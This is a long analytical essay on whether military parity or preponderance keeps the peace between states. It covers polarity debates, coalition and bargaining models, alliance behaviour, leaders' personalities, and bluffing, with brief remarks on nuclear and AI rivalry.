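The greatest difficulty is the small number of cases. Moul counts six wars between European great powers from 1815 to 1939: the Crimean War, the war of 1859 over Italy, the Austro-Prussian and Franco-Prussian wars and the two world wars. Reclassifying one of them would change the results noticeably. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, calls the period since 1945 the longest great-power peace in 500 years, but an earlier data set of his, which Fearon uses, lists the Korean War as a great-power war because American and Chinese troops fought in it.

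### The distribution among all the great powers

Other researchers have compared whole periods instead of pairs. They score how unevenly the great powers' combined capabilities are divided by taking the standard deviation of the powers' shares and dividing it by its maximum possible value. With five powers, the score is 0 if each has 20 per cent and 1 if one has everything. If one has 40 per cent and the others 15 per cent each, the standard deviation is 10, the maximum is 40 and the score is 0.25.

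J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used this score in a 1972 study of major-power war between 1820 and 1965. They found that when capabilities were more evenly spread, there was less war in the nineteenth century, as the balance-of-power school would expect, but more in the twentieth. They measured war by how many months each major power spent fighting, so the two world wars, which were long and drew in nearly every major power, dominate the twentieth-century result.

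Edward Mansfield's work in the early 1990s suggests one way to reconcile the findings for the two centuries. He found that wars involving major powers were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and less frequent when concentration was low or high. Greater equality would then go with more war as concentration fell from high to moderate, and with less war as it fell further. The difference between the centuries could also reflect how well the status quo suited the great powers, which none of these scores measures. The settlement of 1815 suited most of them better than the peace of 1919 did.

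Results also depend on whether the researcher counts wars or measures their size. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman studied major powers from 1816 to 1965 and distinguished the concentration of power in two states from the division of all the powers into two alliance blocs. Wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely to begin when the powers were divided into two blocs.

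All these studies take the distribution of power as given, but balance-of-power theory also predicts that states will create a balance by combining against anyone who threatens to dominate them. Most of the evidence for that came from modern Europe until Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues examined eight cases from other times and places, covering more than two thousand years, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, Qin used bribes and separate deals to break up the coalitions against it, and in 221 BC it conquered the last of its six major rivals. These cases give little reason to expect parity to maintain itself, whatever it does for peace while it lasts.

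### When attack is easier than defence

Equal forces offer little reassurance if whoever attacks first is likely to win. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that war becomes more likely when technology and geography favour attack over defence. Fearon warns against confusing a general advantage for attackers with one state's lead over another. Germany's success with tanks in 1940 showed that it had learned to use them before its opponents did. By the 1970s both sides in central Europe had learned to use tanks, and most analysts thought the tank-heavy forces there favoured the defender.

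Fearon thinks it is hopeless to classify every weapon as offensive or defensive, so he judged each period by how its wars went. He took long, indecisive wars between roughly equal opponents as a sign that defence had the advantage, and short, decisive ones as a sign that attack did. Between 1648 and 1789 armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and Frederick the Great thought a prince could hope to gain little more than "some small city on the frontier". Napoleon's mass armies, and later the railways, made it possible to destroy an enemy's army and reach his capital within weeks.

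| Wars with great powers on both sides | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 4 |
| Wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average length in years | 6.65 | 0.83 |
| Average battle deaths | 228,000 | 112,750 |
| Median battle deaths | 50,500 | 107,000 |

Jervis's argument implies that the nineteenth century should have had more wars, but it had less than a third as many per year. Europe's long peace before 1914 even included the years after 1890, when belief in the offensive was strongest.

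Fearon's explanation is that easy conquest makes war a riskier gamble. Suppose a state values territory at the square root of its share, so that each extra province is worth less to it than the one before. If war gives it everything or nothing with equal chances, the expected value of fighting is 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the territory for certain. If total victory, total defeat and a stalemate that leaves it with half are equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57, and the state needs about 0.32 of the territory to stay at peace. Two such states would both accept any settlement that gives one of them between 0.25 and 0.75 of the territory when war is decisive, but only between 0.32 and 0.68 when stalemate is possible. The average outcome of war is half the territory in both cases, so the wider spread of outcomes is what leaves more room for a deal.

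Rulers had more to lose from war after Napoleon. According to Fearon, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war between 1648 and the French Revolution. A study he cites, covering 1815 to 1975, found that 29.5 per cent of regimes that lost a war were violently removed, as were 44 per cent of those that lost a war they had started. Governments also seem to have chosen their wars more carefully. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800, and about 74 per cent in the nineteenth century.

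That last figure poses a problem for Fearon's method, though. If governments began only the wars they expected to win quickly, nineteenth-century wars would have been short even if technology had not favoured attack. He also compares only two periods, which differed in many other ways. The diplomats at Vienna in 1815 settled many of the quarrels behind earlier wars, and rulers had begun to answer to their peoples for the results of war. Fearon acknowledges that two other patterns fit the usual view that defence favours peace: states seldom fight distant opponents, and nuclear powers have avoided major wars with one another. His evidence shows that an advantage for attack need not lead to frequent war, but not that such an advantage makes the world safer.

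### Nuclear and AI rivals

On balance, the record modestly favours the preponderance school. Near-equals have fought somewhat more often than very unequal states. Among great powers the link appears stronger, but the evidence comes from only a handful of wars. The risk clearly falls only when the gap is very large, and there is little reason to think that a state can make itself safer by outgrowing an equal.

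These data describe nuclear rivals poorly. India is much larger than Pakistan on all six components of the capability index, but the index excludes warheads, so it does not measure the damage Pakistan could do to Indian cities. Moul criticises earlier studies for mixing balances of power with what he calls "balances of terror". The peace since 1945 does not show how much nuclear weapons have contributed, because wars between the strongest states started becoming less frequent long before these weapons existed. By Fearon's figures, those states fought each other about 18 times a century before 1800 and about 5 times a century after Napoleon. Wars between great powers have also become deadlier as they have become rarer, averaging 4.3 million battle deaths in the twentieth century, so a lower probability of war need not mean less expected harm.

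AI is even further from anything in the record. The index includes steel but not computer chips, and every actor in the data is a state. The most reliable finding, that neighbours do most of the fighting, depends on the difficulty of moving armies over long distances, which does not limit a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign. Studies of pairs of states also benefit because national capabilities usually change slowly, as Gibler points out. Two countries that are level in AI in January may not be level in December, and a yearly index would miss much of the change in between.

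## Balances among three or more powers

A third power can decide a contest between two others by joining one of them, so each rival has to consider what the third will do. Political scientists disagree over whether this restrains governments or merely confuses them. In 1964 Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued for having several great powers, while Kenneth Waltz argued for having two. After the Cold War, William Wohlforth argued that one was best.

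### The case for several powers

Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become less frequent as a system moved from two great powers towards many. They argue partly from the number of pairs of powers, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N powers, or one pair for two powers and ten for five. When there are only two powers, every quarrel sets them against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. Among five, a government's opponent on one issue may be its ally on another, so it has less reason to make a permanent enemy of anyone. Powers outside a quarrel can also help to settle it. Wayman gives the example of 1968, when the United States and North Vietnam accepted a French offer of Paris as neutral ground for talks.

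Deutsch and Singer also supposed that a government must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before it moves towards armed conflict. In a system of N powers, a government that divides its attention equally gives each rival a share of 1/(N − 1), which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. If the minimum were 30 per cent, no government that divided its attention equally in a five-power system would reach it.

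But N(N − 1)/2 is also the number of pairs that could quarrel. If there is no minimum, and the risk of war within a pair is proportional to the attention its members give each other, then with five powers each pair is a quarter as dangerous as the single pair in a bipolar system. There are ten pairs, so the expected number of wars is two and a half times as high. If war instead requires both governments to be preoccupied with each other, the risk depends on one side's share of attention multiplied by the other's. Each pair is then one-sixteenth as dangerous, and the expected number of wars is lower than in a bipolar system.

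| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Expected wars if risk follows attention (two powers = 1) | Expected wars if risk follows the product of both sides' attention (two powers = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

So the argument holds only if danger falls faster than attention does, and there is no obvious way to measure this. Governments also do not divide their attention equally. Before 1914, French military planners concentrated on Germany even though there were several other great powers. Deutsch and Singer themselves thought that even multipolar systems would destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than tight bipolar ones. They hoped that a more multipolar world would allow time to find a better basis for order.

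Having several powers does not guarantee cross-cutting ties. During the Second World War, nearly all of the several great powers belonged to one of two camps. Wayman notes that by the early 1970s there were only two superpowers in Europe, but their blocs had loosened. He finds that in the twentieth century wars began more often when the powers formed two blocs, but his nineteenth-century data seem to contradict this. Outsiders can also exploit cross-cutting ties. For example, the Soviet Union won friends among anti-communist Arab governments by arming them against Israel.

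### The case for two powers

Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from divided attention, arguing that a government watching four rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them, while two superpowers know whom to watch and respond quickly to each other's gains. Waltz (2000) still argued that uncertainty about relative strength complicates competition among several powers. In a five-power system, a state that plans to attack another has to guess whether each of the three bystanders will help, resist or stay out, which makes 27 possible combinations. With only two great powers, no bystander is strong enough to matter much.

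Waltz also thought superpowers could control their allies because they did not depend on them. When Britain and France tried to seize the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States forced them to stop, at little risk to its own security. Mearsheimer, who also considers bipolarity the safest arrangement, stresses that a threatened superpower cannot leave resistance to others and has to build up its own forces, which are more dependable than an ally's promises.

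Dale Copeland, another realist, thinks bipolarity has its own danger. A declining power that faces several others hesitates to start a war, because even victory would leave it weaker than the states that stayed out. A declining superpower with only one rival doesn't face that risk, and may attack while the two are still about equal.

The Cold War is the main evidence that bipolarity is stabilising, but it is hard to interpret. Waltz credited the peace partly to second-strike capabilities, which a multipolar system could also have. The way scholars classify older cases is also somewhat circular. Athens and Sparta were the two leading powers of Greece, yet Wayman treats the war between them as a product of multipolarity because each depended on its allies. Athens could not let Sparta's ally Corinth capture Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not let Corinth lose. If dependence on allies makes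 a system multipolar, the claim that allies do not drag bipolar powers into war is true by definition.

### Which states have a protector

Game theorists have asked the narrower question of whether greedy states can all survive when nobody enforces agreements. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) model states that each hold some amount of a single resource and try to maximise it. They assume that the side with more of the resource always wins, that fighting uses up none of it and that the winners divide what the loser had.

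If three states hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of their combined power, any two can defeat the third, so each has a potential protector. The strongest cannot safely attack the weakest alone, because the middle state has good reason to intervene. If the middle state stood aside, the winner would hold 65 per cent and could conquer it next.

The two stronger states could attack the weakest together, but each would have to end up with exactly 50 per cent of the total, since otherwise one could conquer the other. The weakest state can avoid the attack by giving the strongest 10 per cent of the total, which changes the shares from 40, 35 and 25 to 50, 35 and 15. The strongest then has all that it could have gained from the attack, and no state can profit from war. The strongest and the other two combined are evenly matched, so neither side can defeat the other. The middle state will not help the strongest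 to conquer the weakest, because any further gain would give the strongest more than half and allow it to conquer the middle state too.

All three states survive, although the weakest has lost two-fifths of its resources. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) would call this system stability without resource stability. They conclude in their chapter *System stability and the balance of power* that both kinds are possible among any number of states. Neither kind requires equality. In this example, the danger ends when one state holds as much as the other two together.

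If three states hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of total power, the strongest can conquer both of the others even if they ally, because together they have only 40 per cent.

A small state can lack protection even when no state is dominant. If the shares are 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the larger states can defeat the third whichever side the smallest joins, so nobody needs it as an ally. Poland was in much this position in the late eighteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it and preserved the balance at its expense. Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, showed that even a state whose help nobody needs would lose nothing if some coalition were always available to deter any threat, but no such coalition formed for Poland.

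Niou and Ordeshook proved that a balance of power can keep every state alive in at least one idealised world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. They did not prove that it keeps the peace, since states can survive frequent wars in which allies rescue the victim.

War may also be more likely when three states bargain. In Fearon's model, two well-informed rivals can always find a deal that both prefer to war. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, added a third bargainer and found that war could then break out even without private information or a commitment problem. A simple case suggests why. Suppose three equal powers share a territory worth 1, and any two can be sure of defeating the third, losing 0.1 each in the fighting. However they divide the territory, some pair holds no more than two-thirds of it and would have 0.8 after a war, so that pair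 has a reason to attack. A commitment problem, which can cause war between two states, may prevent it here, because each partner has to wonder what the other will do once the third state is gone.

### Buck-passing and chain-ganging

In the frictionless version, the middle state gains nothing by waiting. Real wars weaken the states that fight them, so the middle state may prefer to let the other two fight. Suppose the state with 40 conquers the state with 25, but the fighting destroys 30 of their combined 65. The winner is left with 35, the same as the middle state. If the conquest is quick and destroys only 5, the winner has 60 and the middle state is in danger of being conquered next.

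In buck-passing, a state leaves others to stop an aggressor. The opposite error is chain-ganging, in which a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Rough parity between allies makes chain-ganging more likely. If two allies with 25 units of power each face a rival with 50, the loss of one leaves the other outnumbered two to one. A superpower with 45 units whose ally has 5 can lose that ally and still nearly match the rival.

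Waltz blamed chain-ganging for the First World War and buck-passing for the Second. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, objected that a theory that predicts two opposite errors gives a government no idea which to guard against. They argued that leaders who expect attackers to win quickly will rush to save an ally (chain-ganging), while those who expect a stalemate will wait (buck-passing).

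Before 1914 most European leaders expected quick victories. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France quickly before turning on Russia. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had planned to hold the French frontier and make only a limited attack on Russia, which might have confined a war to eastern Europe. Schlieffen's plan left few German troops in the east, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army there and ran risks to preserve it. France depended on Russia in the same way. In November 1912, when Austria-Hungary partly mobilised during a war in the Balkans, the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". His war minister complained that Russia was responding too weakly. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it was ready, to draw German troops away from France.

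By the late 1930s, the experience of trench warfare in the First World War had led leaders to expect a long stalemate. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would fight each other to a standstill. Stalin announced in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks for the benefit of other countries.

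According to Christensen and Snyder, leaders underestimated the strength of defence in 1914 and of attack in the late 1930s. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union a year later, when Stalin had no great-power ally left on the continent.

Christensen and Snyder answer some rival explanations well. Ideology cannot explain why France and the Soviet Union failed to combine in the 1930s, since republican France had made a close alliance with the Tsar. The lack of a Soviet-German border cannot explain it either, because the two countries shared one after September 1939 and Stalin still stood aside. Christensen and Snyder are less convincing on the possibility that leaders avoided tight alliances because they blamed such alliances for the war in 1914, as they found little evidence for this but admit that they did not look very hard.

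With only two cases to explain, a theorist can also fairly easily find a factor that differed between them. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that chain-ganging did not cause even the First World War, its leading example, and draws on research into how allies restrain one another. The 1912 crisis also gives reason to doubt the example, because the same powers had much the same alliances and the same faith in the offensive, yet no general war followed. Russia's supplies were too low for it to fight, and its leaders believed that Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back. Close alliances between near-equals may have helped a Balkan quarrel spread in 1914, but they did not make its spread inevitable.

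### The case for one power

Wohlforth defines a unipolar system as one in which no counterbalance is possible, as when three states hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of total power. In 1999 he argued that such a system promotes peace because no state is strong enough to challenge the leader for first place. He also argued that the other major states have less reason to compete with one another over the balance of power, because the leader's strength limits what any of them could gain.

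The coalition models suggest that a state with 60 per cent of the resources could conquer all the others, but the United States did not try to. John Ikenberry, a liberal theorist, attributes the peace to American restraint after 1945, when the United States built institutions that gave weaker states a voice and some assurance against domination. If he is right, the peace depended on American aims and institutions as well as American strength.

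Monteiro replies to Wohlforth that unipolarity produces wars of another kind. A weak state that quarrels with the only great power has no other great power to turn to, so it must give way or face its opponent alone. If the great power withdraws from a region, the states there may fight one another.

A world with one great power is safe from great-power war only until a second emerges. Waltz thought unipolarity was the least durable arrangement because weaker states fear unbalanced power, even when the state that holds it behaves well, and try to increase their own power.

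### Is the world bipolar or multipolar now?

Governments and scholars disagree about how power is now distributed. Germany's National Security Strategy calls the world multipolar, as Internationale Politik Quarterly reports, and Mearsheimer agrees. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* uses the term "unbalanced multipolarity" because power is spreading from the superpowers to middle powers. In a 2026 book, Randall Schweller describes an "unbalanced bipolarity" like that of 1945 to 1970. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar because the United States was still safely ahead of China. The Asia Power Index for 2025 classes both countries as superpowers, with the United States ahead in military capacity and China ahead in economic relationships and diplomatic influence.

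Judging by the coalition models, a useful question is whether the other powers could together outweigh the strongest. If, for illustration, the United States had 45 per cent of the three leading powers' combined strength, China 40 and Russia 15, any two would outweigh the third, and Russia could tip the balance despite being far weaker than either of the others. If the United States had 55 per cent, it would be stronger whichever side Russia chose. Near parity between the two leaders therefore raises the value of a much weaker third power and makes the leaders more dependent on allies than Waltz supposed. Something like this happened in 1972, when President Nixon went to Beijing partly to gain leverage over Moscow, although China was much weaker than either superpower. The arithmetic fits diplomacy and conventional war better than conquest, since all three countries have nuclear weapons.

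America's Asian allies face the choice between buck-passing and chain-ganging more directly. The United States has separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expected rivalry between the United States and China to leave these allies less room to hedge. If Christensen and Snyder are right, Japan's policy in a war over Taiwan would depend on how long its leaders expected the war to last. They would have to commit in advance if they thought China could take the island in days, but could wait to see how the United States fared if they expected a long blockade.

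Power in AI may be distributed differently from military power. Segal calls the technology bipolar, but by his figures for chip clusters, the United States had far more computing capacity in 2025 than all other countries combined. That looks closer to unipolarity. But private companies own much of this capacity, so counting it as one country's power assumes that the US government could direct how they use it.

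## Whether a balance can restrain actors who want power for itself

A state that wants territory, glory or control over others has a reason to upset a balance of power even when it faces no threat. Whether an equally powerful rival can restrain such a state depends on what the state wants and how much it will risk to get it.

### Safety, gain and domination

Defensive and offensive realists disagree about how much power states want, but both think states want it out of fear. Defensive realists think most states stop at a moderate amount because further expansion would unite others against them. In Mearsheimer's offensive theory, a great power leaves an equal alone only while the risks of attacking seem to outweigh the gains.

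Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) and *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that theories based on fear leave out the states that cause most of the trouble. If every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. Realists can reply that states never know that the others want only security. But Schweller also argued that some states want what they lack more than they value what they have. Such states often join the stronger side because it has more spoils to share, whereas a balance of power depends on states joining the weaker side. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was close to defeat.

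In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) finds that neither realist school fully explains daredevil aggression such as Russia's war on Ukraine, because both assume that states pursue security. That assumption comes indirectly from theories of natural selection, which suggest that careless states should die out. Rendall answers that a state can survive with many different policies. If so, competition will not reliably eliminate reckless states.

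### Fearful and greedy rivals

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how rivals respond to firmness. In the spiral model, both sides are afraid. One adds troops to protect itself, the other mistakes this for preparation for an attack and adds its own, and each round makes war more likely. In the deterrence model, one side is greedy and looks for weakness, so a concession encourages it to demand more. Writers often illustrate the spiral model with the arms race before 1914 and the deterrence model with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

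A government that does not know which kind of rival it faces has to weigh the danger of provoking a fearful one against the danger of tempting a greedy one. Suppose building up its forces brings a 20 per cent risk of war with a fearful rival and a 10 per cent risk with a greedy one, while holding back brings risks of 5 and 40 per cent. The two policies are equally dangerous if the chance that the rival is greedy is one in three. If the government thinks the chance is higher, it should build up.

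Governments often guess badly. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long. Churchill saw that mistake but was confident of being right to trust Stalin, and Truman also expected Stalin to keep agreements. (Althaus and Baumann allow that politicians may have said some of these things only to please an ally.)

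A state's military purchases can reveal its motives. A government that arms out of fear should be satisfied with fortresses, which protect it without threatening anyone, whereas one that plans a conquest needs forces that can advance. But when the same weapons serve for both attack and defence, purchases no longer reveal motives, and two equally armed states may each be content with the balance but unable to prove it.

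### Rivals who prefer to gamble

Even greedy states can reach a deal if they are not risk-seeking, but greed makes the peace more fragile. If a war would destroy 10 units of each state's wealth, that loss equals 0.1 of the territory's value to a state that values it at 100 units, but only 0.01 to a state that values it at 1,000. When two equally strong states both value the territory at 1,000 instead of 100, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 of the territory to 0.02. They will then fight if each overrates its chance of winning by just over one percentage point.

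Risk-seeking makes peace harder to keep. Suppose each state values a share x of the territory at x². An equal split is then worth 0.25 to each. If they fight at even odds, the winner takes everything, and fighting lowers the value to each side by 0.1, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, so both prefer to fight. To prefer peace, each would need a share of at least about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. Two such shares add up to about 1.26, more than the whole territory, so no division satisfies both. Tossing a coin for the whole territory would be worth 0.5 to each, but the loser could still go to war.

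Unequal strength can help here. If A wins with probability p, A needs a share of √(p − 0.1) and B needs √(0.9 − p). The sum of these shares is largest when p is 0.5 and stays above 1 until one side has about an 89 per cent chance of winning. Military parity is therefore the worst distribution for two gamblers, who can reach a deal only if one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

If only A is a gambler, a cautious B can keep the peace by conceding territory. Suppose B values a share y at √y, so that each extra piece matters less than the last. At even odds B expects a value of 0.4 from war, the same as it would get from holding 0.16 of the territory for certain. Any settlement that gives A between 0.63 and 0.84 of the territory will then keep the peace. Although B is as strong as A, it gets little more than a third of the territory at best.

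### Leaders who gamble to keep office

Fearon set risk-seeking leaders aside as unusual. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) show how leaders with ordinary tastes can behave as if they liked risk. In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of a majority of the people whose backing matters.

Suppose there are 200 such people, and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of the disputed territory. With a share of 0.4, the leader can expect about 80 supporters and will almost certainly fall. A gamble with equal chances of a 0.2 share and a 0.6 share yields the same share on average but raises the leader's chance of survival to about one half. A leader who already has 0.6 has no reason to take such a risk. The supporters might do better to promise to spare a leader who accepts a poor settlement, but they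 would have no reason to keep the promise afterwards.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to the winter of 1916–17. Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war. They were unwilling to offer the working class political reform, so they needed annexations and indemnities to reward it for its sacrifices. British leaders expected to win and could also offer more people the vote. They knew that German submarines were a serious threat, but in December 1916 the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced terms that they knew Germany would refuse. On 9 January 1917 Germany decided to launch unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war.

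The case fits the model, but Goemans and Fey offer it only to show that the mechanism can operate. Germany's naval staff had also predicted that submarines would defeat Britain within months, so overconfidence may explain part of the decision.

The effect of military parity in such a model depends on how much territory each leader needs to stay in office. If each needs only 0.4 of the territory, an even split keeps both in office and neither wants to gamble. If each needs at least 0.6, no division can keep both in office.

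### Ambition against ambition

James Madison argued that officials who want power for themselves can be made to restrain one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), defending the proposed American constitution. The constitution gave each branch of government the means to resist the others and tied officials' personal interests to the powers of their offices. A senator who wants power then has a selfish reason to stop a president from taking the Senate's powers.

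Ambitious states can check one another in a similar way. Stalin was a dictator, but the Soviet army did more than any other to destroy Hitler's. Yet less than two years before they went to war, Stalin and Hitler had divided Poland between them. Ambition gave each a reason to resist the other, but also to cooperate against a weaker state while it suited them.

The rival branches in Madison's scheme also have protections that states lack. A president who loses a fight with Congress normally stays in office until the term ends, and the Senate cannot take over the courts. The constitution assigns each branch its powers, judges can rule on disputes, and voters can remove officials who overreach. Madison regarded dependence on the people as the main control on government and rivalry between the branches as an extra precaution. He also expected little from rivalry without a government. The same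 essay describes a state of nature in which the weak have no security against the strong, and even the strong feel uncertain enough to accept a common authority.

Constitutional checks can still help keep the peace between states by restraining leaders at home. They did so only partly during the Vietnam War. Congress repealed the resolution authorising the use of force and tried to cut off funds, but President Nixon kept escalating and turned on his domestic critics.

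### Leaders' personalities and backgrounds

Nixon is one of the main cases in Harden's *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration* (2021). Harden scored the nineteen US presidents who served between 1897 and 2008 for grandiose narcissism, meaning an inflated self-image and a need to promote and protect it. The scores came from personality questionnaires that biographers and other experts had filled in about the presidents they studied. Lyndon Johnson had the highest score, 2.2, and William McKinley the lowest, −1.1. Each additional point multiplied the odds that the country was at war in a given year by about 3.6. Wars also lasted longer under more narcissistic presidents.

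This evidence is thin because it covers only eleven wars. Johnson and Nixon, who ranked first and third, both fought in Vietnam and together account for 45 per cent of the days at war in Harden's data. Theodore Roosevelt ranked second and fought no war as president, while Harry Truman scored below average and spent 1,063 days at war. Harden also tried a model that makes fewer assumptions about how long wars last, and in most versions no variable was statistically significant.

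Harden's comparison of two presidents has a similar weakness. Dwight Eisenhower, who scored low, ended the Korean War about six months after taking office, whereas Nixon took four years to leave Vietnam. But Stalin died soon after Eisenhower's inauguration, and the new Soviet leaders were tired of the war.

An earlier paper by Harden, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), finds that more narcissistic presidents preferred to confront great powers, and to do so without allies. If that is right, an equal's strength may attract such leaders as well as deter them, since beating a weak country brings little glory. Harden's example is Nixon's decision in October 1969 to fly nuclear-armed bombers near Soviet territory, to suggest that he was reckless enough to use nuclear weapons over the Vietnam War. The bluff gained him nothing, but it did not lead to war.

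Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, studied over 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. They found that military service without combat raised the probability that a leader would start a militarised dispute in a given year by 55 per cent, compared with no service. Having been a rebel raised it by 58 per cent. Combat veterans were no more likely than civilians to start disputes, except in military regimes and extreme autocracies. Horowitz and Stam suggest that service makes leaders comfortable with force, and that combat teaches most of them how much harm it does. Former rebels have already taken an extreme risk and, in many cases, seen it succeed. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), in *The Experiences That Matter I*, similarly attribute the behaviour of Mao Zedong and Muammar Qaddafi partly to their belief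 that violence works.

Countries in danger might choose such leaders because they expect a fight. Horowitz and Stam tried to account for this by controlling for whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years. The results held for weak and strong states alike. However, the study measured each state's share of world power, not its strength relative to a particular rival, so it does not show whether facing an equally strong rival restrained these leaders.

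### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann write about a more extreme kind of leader. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Such people seek power and are often good at getting it, as Hitler, Stalin and Mao were. Althaus and Baumann expect them to take more risks, make more threats and compromise less, so that their conflicts are more likely to end in catastrophe. Althaus and Baumann fear most that such a leader could use advanced AI to gain permanent control of the world.

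They concede that the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen conflict and other broad dangers is "fairly weak", and they think extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personality. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Critics add that institutions shape what a ruler gains by killing, so a person with the same traits may murder rivals in a dictatorship but not in a democracy. Torturing dissidents is also weaker evidence of a sadistic character when a regime expects its officials to do it.

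Althaus and Baumann reply that personality still matters within a system. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, emphasises belief instead and warns that fanatics might still endorse their values after careful reflection.

If Althaus and Baumann are even partly right, the case for preponderance weakens. Overwhelming strength may prevent war better than military parity does, but it removes the outside limits on whoever holds it, and a malevolent successor could inherit it from a benign leader. Parity makes it harder for one bad ruler to harm everyone.

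### Which motives parity restrains

The bargaining model gives a rough measure of how well military parity restrains different motives. The table shows how costly war must be for each side to keep the peace. It assumes two equally strong states with the same motive, an equal split of the territory, and a war in which the winner takes everything.

| What the states want | Value of half the territory | Value of war before costs | Cost needed to prevent war |
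|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (a share x is worth √x) | 0.71 | 0.5 | none |
| Gain (x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Gain, with a taste for risk (x²) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Supremacy (only the whole counts) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Equal strength best restrains states that want safety, unless fear of a surprise attack drives them to strike first. It also restrains states that want territory, as long as they judge the odds fairly accurately. States that are willing to gamble, or that care only about being supreme, are restrained only if war would be ruinous, so the damage a rival can do matters more for them than whether the two are equal.

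Hatred is different, because a state that hates its rival counts the rival's losses as gains. Suppose each side loses 0.1 by fighting and values harm to the other as much as it dislikes harm to itself. Each then expects 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.5, from war, and the bargaining range disappears. If they hate each other more than that, a more destructive war becomes more attractive. Few governments have been so indifferent to their own losses. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one contributor contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but would in principle accept a compromise.

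A rival's motives therefore matter at least as much as its strength, and they are easier to fake.

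## Deception between equally skilled rivals

A greedy government gains by appearing frightened, and a weak one gains by appearing strong. If two rivals are equally good at this deception, and both know it, their lies might have no effect, since neither would believe the other. But a government that has learned to ignore its rival's lies may also ignore the rival's true warnings.

### Signals that anyone can send

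In Fearon's account of war, each rival has a reason to misrepresent how strong it is and what it would fight for. If a government could win a province just by saying it would fight for it, every government that wanted the province would say so, including those with no intention of fighting. Rivals would then learn nothing from the statement. Theorists call messages that require no sacrifice from the sender cheap talk. Cheap talk works well between two drivers who must agree on a side of the road, because neither gains by misleading the other.

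Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on convention, such as a diplomatic note, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is behaviour that observers treat as evidence in itself because they think a state could not easily fake it. A general may doubt a speech about the size of a rival's army but trust his own count of its troop trains. But once the rival learns what he is counting, it can run empty trains. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and German intelligence took it for the main invasion force.

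### How bluffing devalues a threat

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will fight over a disputed island. A rival that will fight threatens war 90 per cent of the time, while one that won't fight bluffs by threatening war 30 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such crises, the 400 rivals that will fight make 360 threats, and the 600 that won't make 180. Of the 540 threats, 360 are genuine, so a threat should raise the government's estimate from 40 to 67 per cent.

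If bluffers threaten 80 per cent of the time, they make 480 threats. Only 360 of the 840 threats are then genuine, and a threat raises the estimate to 0.43. If bluffers threatened 90 per cent of the time, as often as resolved rivals do, the government would learn nothing from a threat.

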